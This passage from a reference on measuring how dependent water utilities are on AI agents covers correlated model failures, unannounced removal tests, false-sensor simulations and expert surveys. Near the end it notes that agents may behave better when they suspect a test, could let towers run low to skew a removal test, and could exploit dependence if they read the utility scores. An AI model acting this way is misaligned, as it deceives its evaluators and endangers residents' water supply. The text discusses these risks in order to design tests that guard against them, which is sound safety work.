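Using several suppliers should lower β, but *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), written for insurers, puts the combined market share of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at 80 percent. It adds that each provider has several model families with different weaknesses. It also mentions the shared risk that a provider may retire a widely used model, leaving all its users without it even though nothing has failed.

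Experiments show that different models share errors. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 study in which 27 people independently wrote the same program. In the new study, AI coding agents wrote the program in three programming languages, using models from several companies, and 48 versions passed the entry test. In a million test cases, two or more versions failed together 429 times, whereas independent failures would have produced about 115 such cases. Many shared errors came from parts of the specification that were ambiguous or hard to implement. A utility that gives agents from two suppliers the same unclear instructions could have the same problem.

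Combining versions still removed about two thirds of the failures. Over the million cases, a single version failed 387 times on average, while groups of three that took a majority vote averaged 131 failures, and 68 percent of the groups never failed. If the versions had failed independently, a group of three would have averaged less than one failure.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a better guide than the supplier's name to which models will fail together. They collected answers from 38 language models to open-ended questions and measured how well a compression program could shorten two models' answers when they were combined, compared with when they were separate. Models whose answers had less structure in common were less likely to choose the same wrong answer in ten other sets of test questions.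 The link was modest, with an average correlation of −0.22 after adjusting for ability and similarity of meaning. When groups of five models answered by majority vote, those chosen by this measure gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than equally able groups.

Both studies used tasks very different from plant control, and Tieman and Markou leave tool-using agents for later work. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI risks to infrastructure, says that evidence on how AI failures spread between systems remains sparse. Nobody has yet measured β for waterworks that use AI, but the two experiments make it unreasonable to assume that β is zero just because the utilities bought their AI from different companies.

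### Tests that would supply the numbers

Staff can measure m by switching the agent off without warning and running the plant without it. The test is unannounced because a crew that knew the date could bring in its best people and fill the towers beforehand. CISA's *Primary Mitigations to Reduce Cyber Threats to Operational Technology* already advises operators to practise manual control and routinely test their standby systems.

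Such a test does not have to leave anyone short of water. If the utility in the example starts with full towers and runs the test for 12 hours, the plant draws three hours' worth of water from storage at m = 0.75. At m = 0.25 it draws nine, which leaves 15 hours' worth. Staff measure m directly, and the formula then gives the unmet need for the full four days. A supervisor who knows about the test should be able to end it at any time, the interlocks should stay on, and the agent's pending tasks have to stop with it. Utilities could start with one pumping station in a season of low demand.

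A single 12-hour test can overstate or understate how well a crew would perform over several days, because the crew may grow tired or may find better ways to work, as staff did at UNFI and Norsk Hydro. CISA has asked operators to plan for running in isolation for weeks to months, according to TechInformed's *CISA tells critical infrastructure operators to plan for isolation*, so at least some tests should last several shifts. Measuring R, the time to restore conventional automation, needs a separate rehearsal, which staff could do on spare equipment.

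Repeated tests would also reveal a decline before it mattered. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (2025) recommends comparing what people achieve with and without an AI tool over time. If output with the tool rises while output without it falls, the fallback is weakening. Shelby similarly holds that a documented fallback that lacks staff and practice should count as no fallback.

Removal tests show little about what an agent does when its information is wrong. To test this, the utility can connect the agent to a simulated plant and give it false sensor data, such as readings from a stuck level gauge or a chlorine reading that slowly drifts. Software companies have long used chaos engineering, which means causing faults on purpose to see whether their services survive, and *ReliabilityBench* (2026) applies it to language-model agents. *From Detection to Action* tests the agents' proposed actions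 in a simulator with the fault still present.

The evaluator would record the harm in person-days, the time until someone notices, and how conventional control performs in the same scenarios. Slow drift deserves particular attention. Shelby warns that an AI system can keep responding on time while its answers get steadily worse, which alarms designed to detect outages would miss.

To estimate β, the share of failures that all sites have in common, the evaluator runs the same scenarios in simulations of several sites that use the model. Suppose ten sites each run 100 scenarios and 50 of the 1,000 runs fail. If all ten sites fail in the same two scenarios and the other 30 failures are scattered, 20 of the 50 failures are shared, which suggests a β of about 0.4. The estimate applies only to the kinds of scenario the evaluator chose. Utilities should rehearse the simultaneous removal of all ten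 agents only on paper, since a real test would take away the help they rely on if something goes wrong.

### Established practice and new proposals

No utility seems to have tried the right-hand column of this table.

| Element | Established practice | This reference's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Importance measures | Ranking equipment and human actions at nuclear plants | Separate fragility and leverage scores for an AI agent |
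| Unit of harm | Probability of an accident | Person-days of unmet need |
| Beta-factor model | Similar parts in one plant | Utilities that share an AI model |
| Removal | Drills in manual operation | Switching off an AI agent without warning to score it |
| False data | Deliberate faults in software and simulated plants | Scoring the results in person-days and estimating β across sites |

### Objections to weighting by consequence

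Critics could fairly say that the probabilities are made up. The two scores avoid part of this problem, because they don't use the agent's own chance of failure, and staff can measure m, R and B. β remains a guess, but a rough value can be enough. For any β between 0.01 and 0.5, the chance that all ten utilities fail together is between 0.0001 and 0.005, which is at least 10¹⁶ times higher than 10⁻²⁰. Rausand suggests starting with rough estimates and then looking for better data on the parts that matter most. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) adds that assessors should document their uncertainty and reasoning.

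The objection is stronger for misaligned agents, because an agent trying to cause harm might do far more damage than the fragility score indicates. A more cautious method is to ignore what the agent is likely to do and score the worst outcome that its access to the equipment allows.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which advises the US nuclear regulator, described the limits of the older measures in *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000). An incomplete risk model distorts the ranking of parts. The thresholds for calling a part important are somewhat arbitrary and differ between plants. A group of parts can also be important even if none of them is important alone.

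A regulator who works down a list ranked by total harm might never reach a small town. If Braham lost 12 days' supply, as in the earlier case of a wrecked pump, its 1,700 residents would lose 20,400 person-days. That is about 2 percent of the city's score in the worked example, although each Braham resident would lose six times as much as each city resident. Showing the loss per person beside the total would help, as would a limit on unmet need that applies to every town. Adding up the scores of towns that share a model would also help, since 49 towns like Braham using the same agent would match the city's score.

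Agents may also behave better when they suspect a test, which makes the simulations with false data less reliable. Removal tests are harder to cheat, since they measure what people and equipment can do while the agent is off. But an agent that expected the test could still influence the result, for example by letting the towers run low beforehand so that removal looked too harmful. Evaluators should choose the time at random, record the state of the plant when the test starts, and correct for low stocks.

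A list of the utilities with the worst scores would help attackers. It would also help a misaligned agent, which can exploit people's dependence only if it knows about it. Individual scores should therefore stay with the utility and its regulator, on computers that the agent can't read. But if everything were secret, residents could not tell whether their utility had let its fallback deteriorate. Regulators could publish the method and the number of utilities in each state that passed a removal test in the past year, without naming those that failed.

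### Comparison with expert judgement

Asking experts is quicker than testing hundreds of plants. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts in three rounds in late 2025. After each round, the experts saw the others' ratings and reasons and could change their own, a procedure known as the Delphi method. They rated how vulnerable 14 sectors were to 24 kinds of AI risk, and rated information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable.

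That order differs from one based on what people need to survive, mostly because the experts rated each sector's vulnerability to risks from AI, not how much people depend on it. The study grouped utilities with shops, warehouses and transport, so it can't show what the experts thought about drinking water or electricity alone. It also grouped farming with mining, construction and manufacturing. That category received lower ratings, which Saeri and colleagues link to its limited use of AI. A sector that feeds everyone can therefore rank low because it has not yet adopted much AI, and that could change within a few years.

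The study's scale of harm also fits infrastructure poorly. It lists a city-wide power outage as an example of "minor" damage and describes physical harm at that level as injuries without loss of life, but the New York blackout of 2003 killed many people. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the examples at each level may not be equivalent across different kinds of harm. They also note that their panel consisted of AI risk specialists, who may be more worried than other experts and less accurate than trained forecasters.

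The ratings are still useful for judging what a removal test can't measure, such as how likely AI systems are to develop dangerous abilities. Experts ranked overreliance on AI eighth among their top concerns but only 20th of the 24 risks by severity. The study suggests this may be because the severity scale missed something they cared about, or because people worry more about risks outside their own field.

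Nuclear plants use both calculation and judgement to decide which parts are important. A panel of experts makes the final decision, and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards recommended giving the panel the results of other methods and showing it how the ranking changes with the assumptions. A panel for AI in infrastructure would need people who have run a waterworks or a grid by hand, because they are the most likely to notice when a claimed m of 0.75 is unrealistic.
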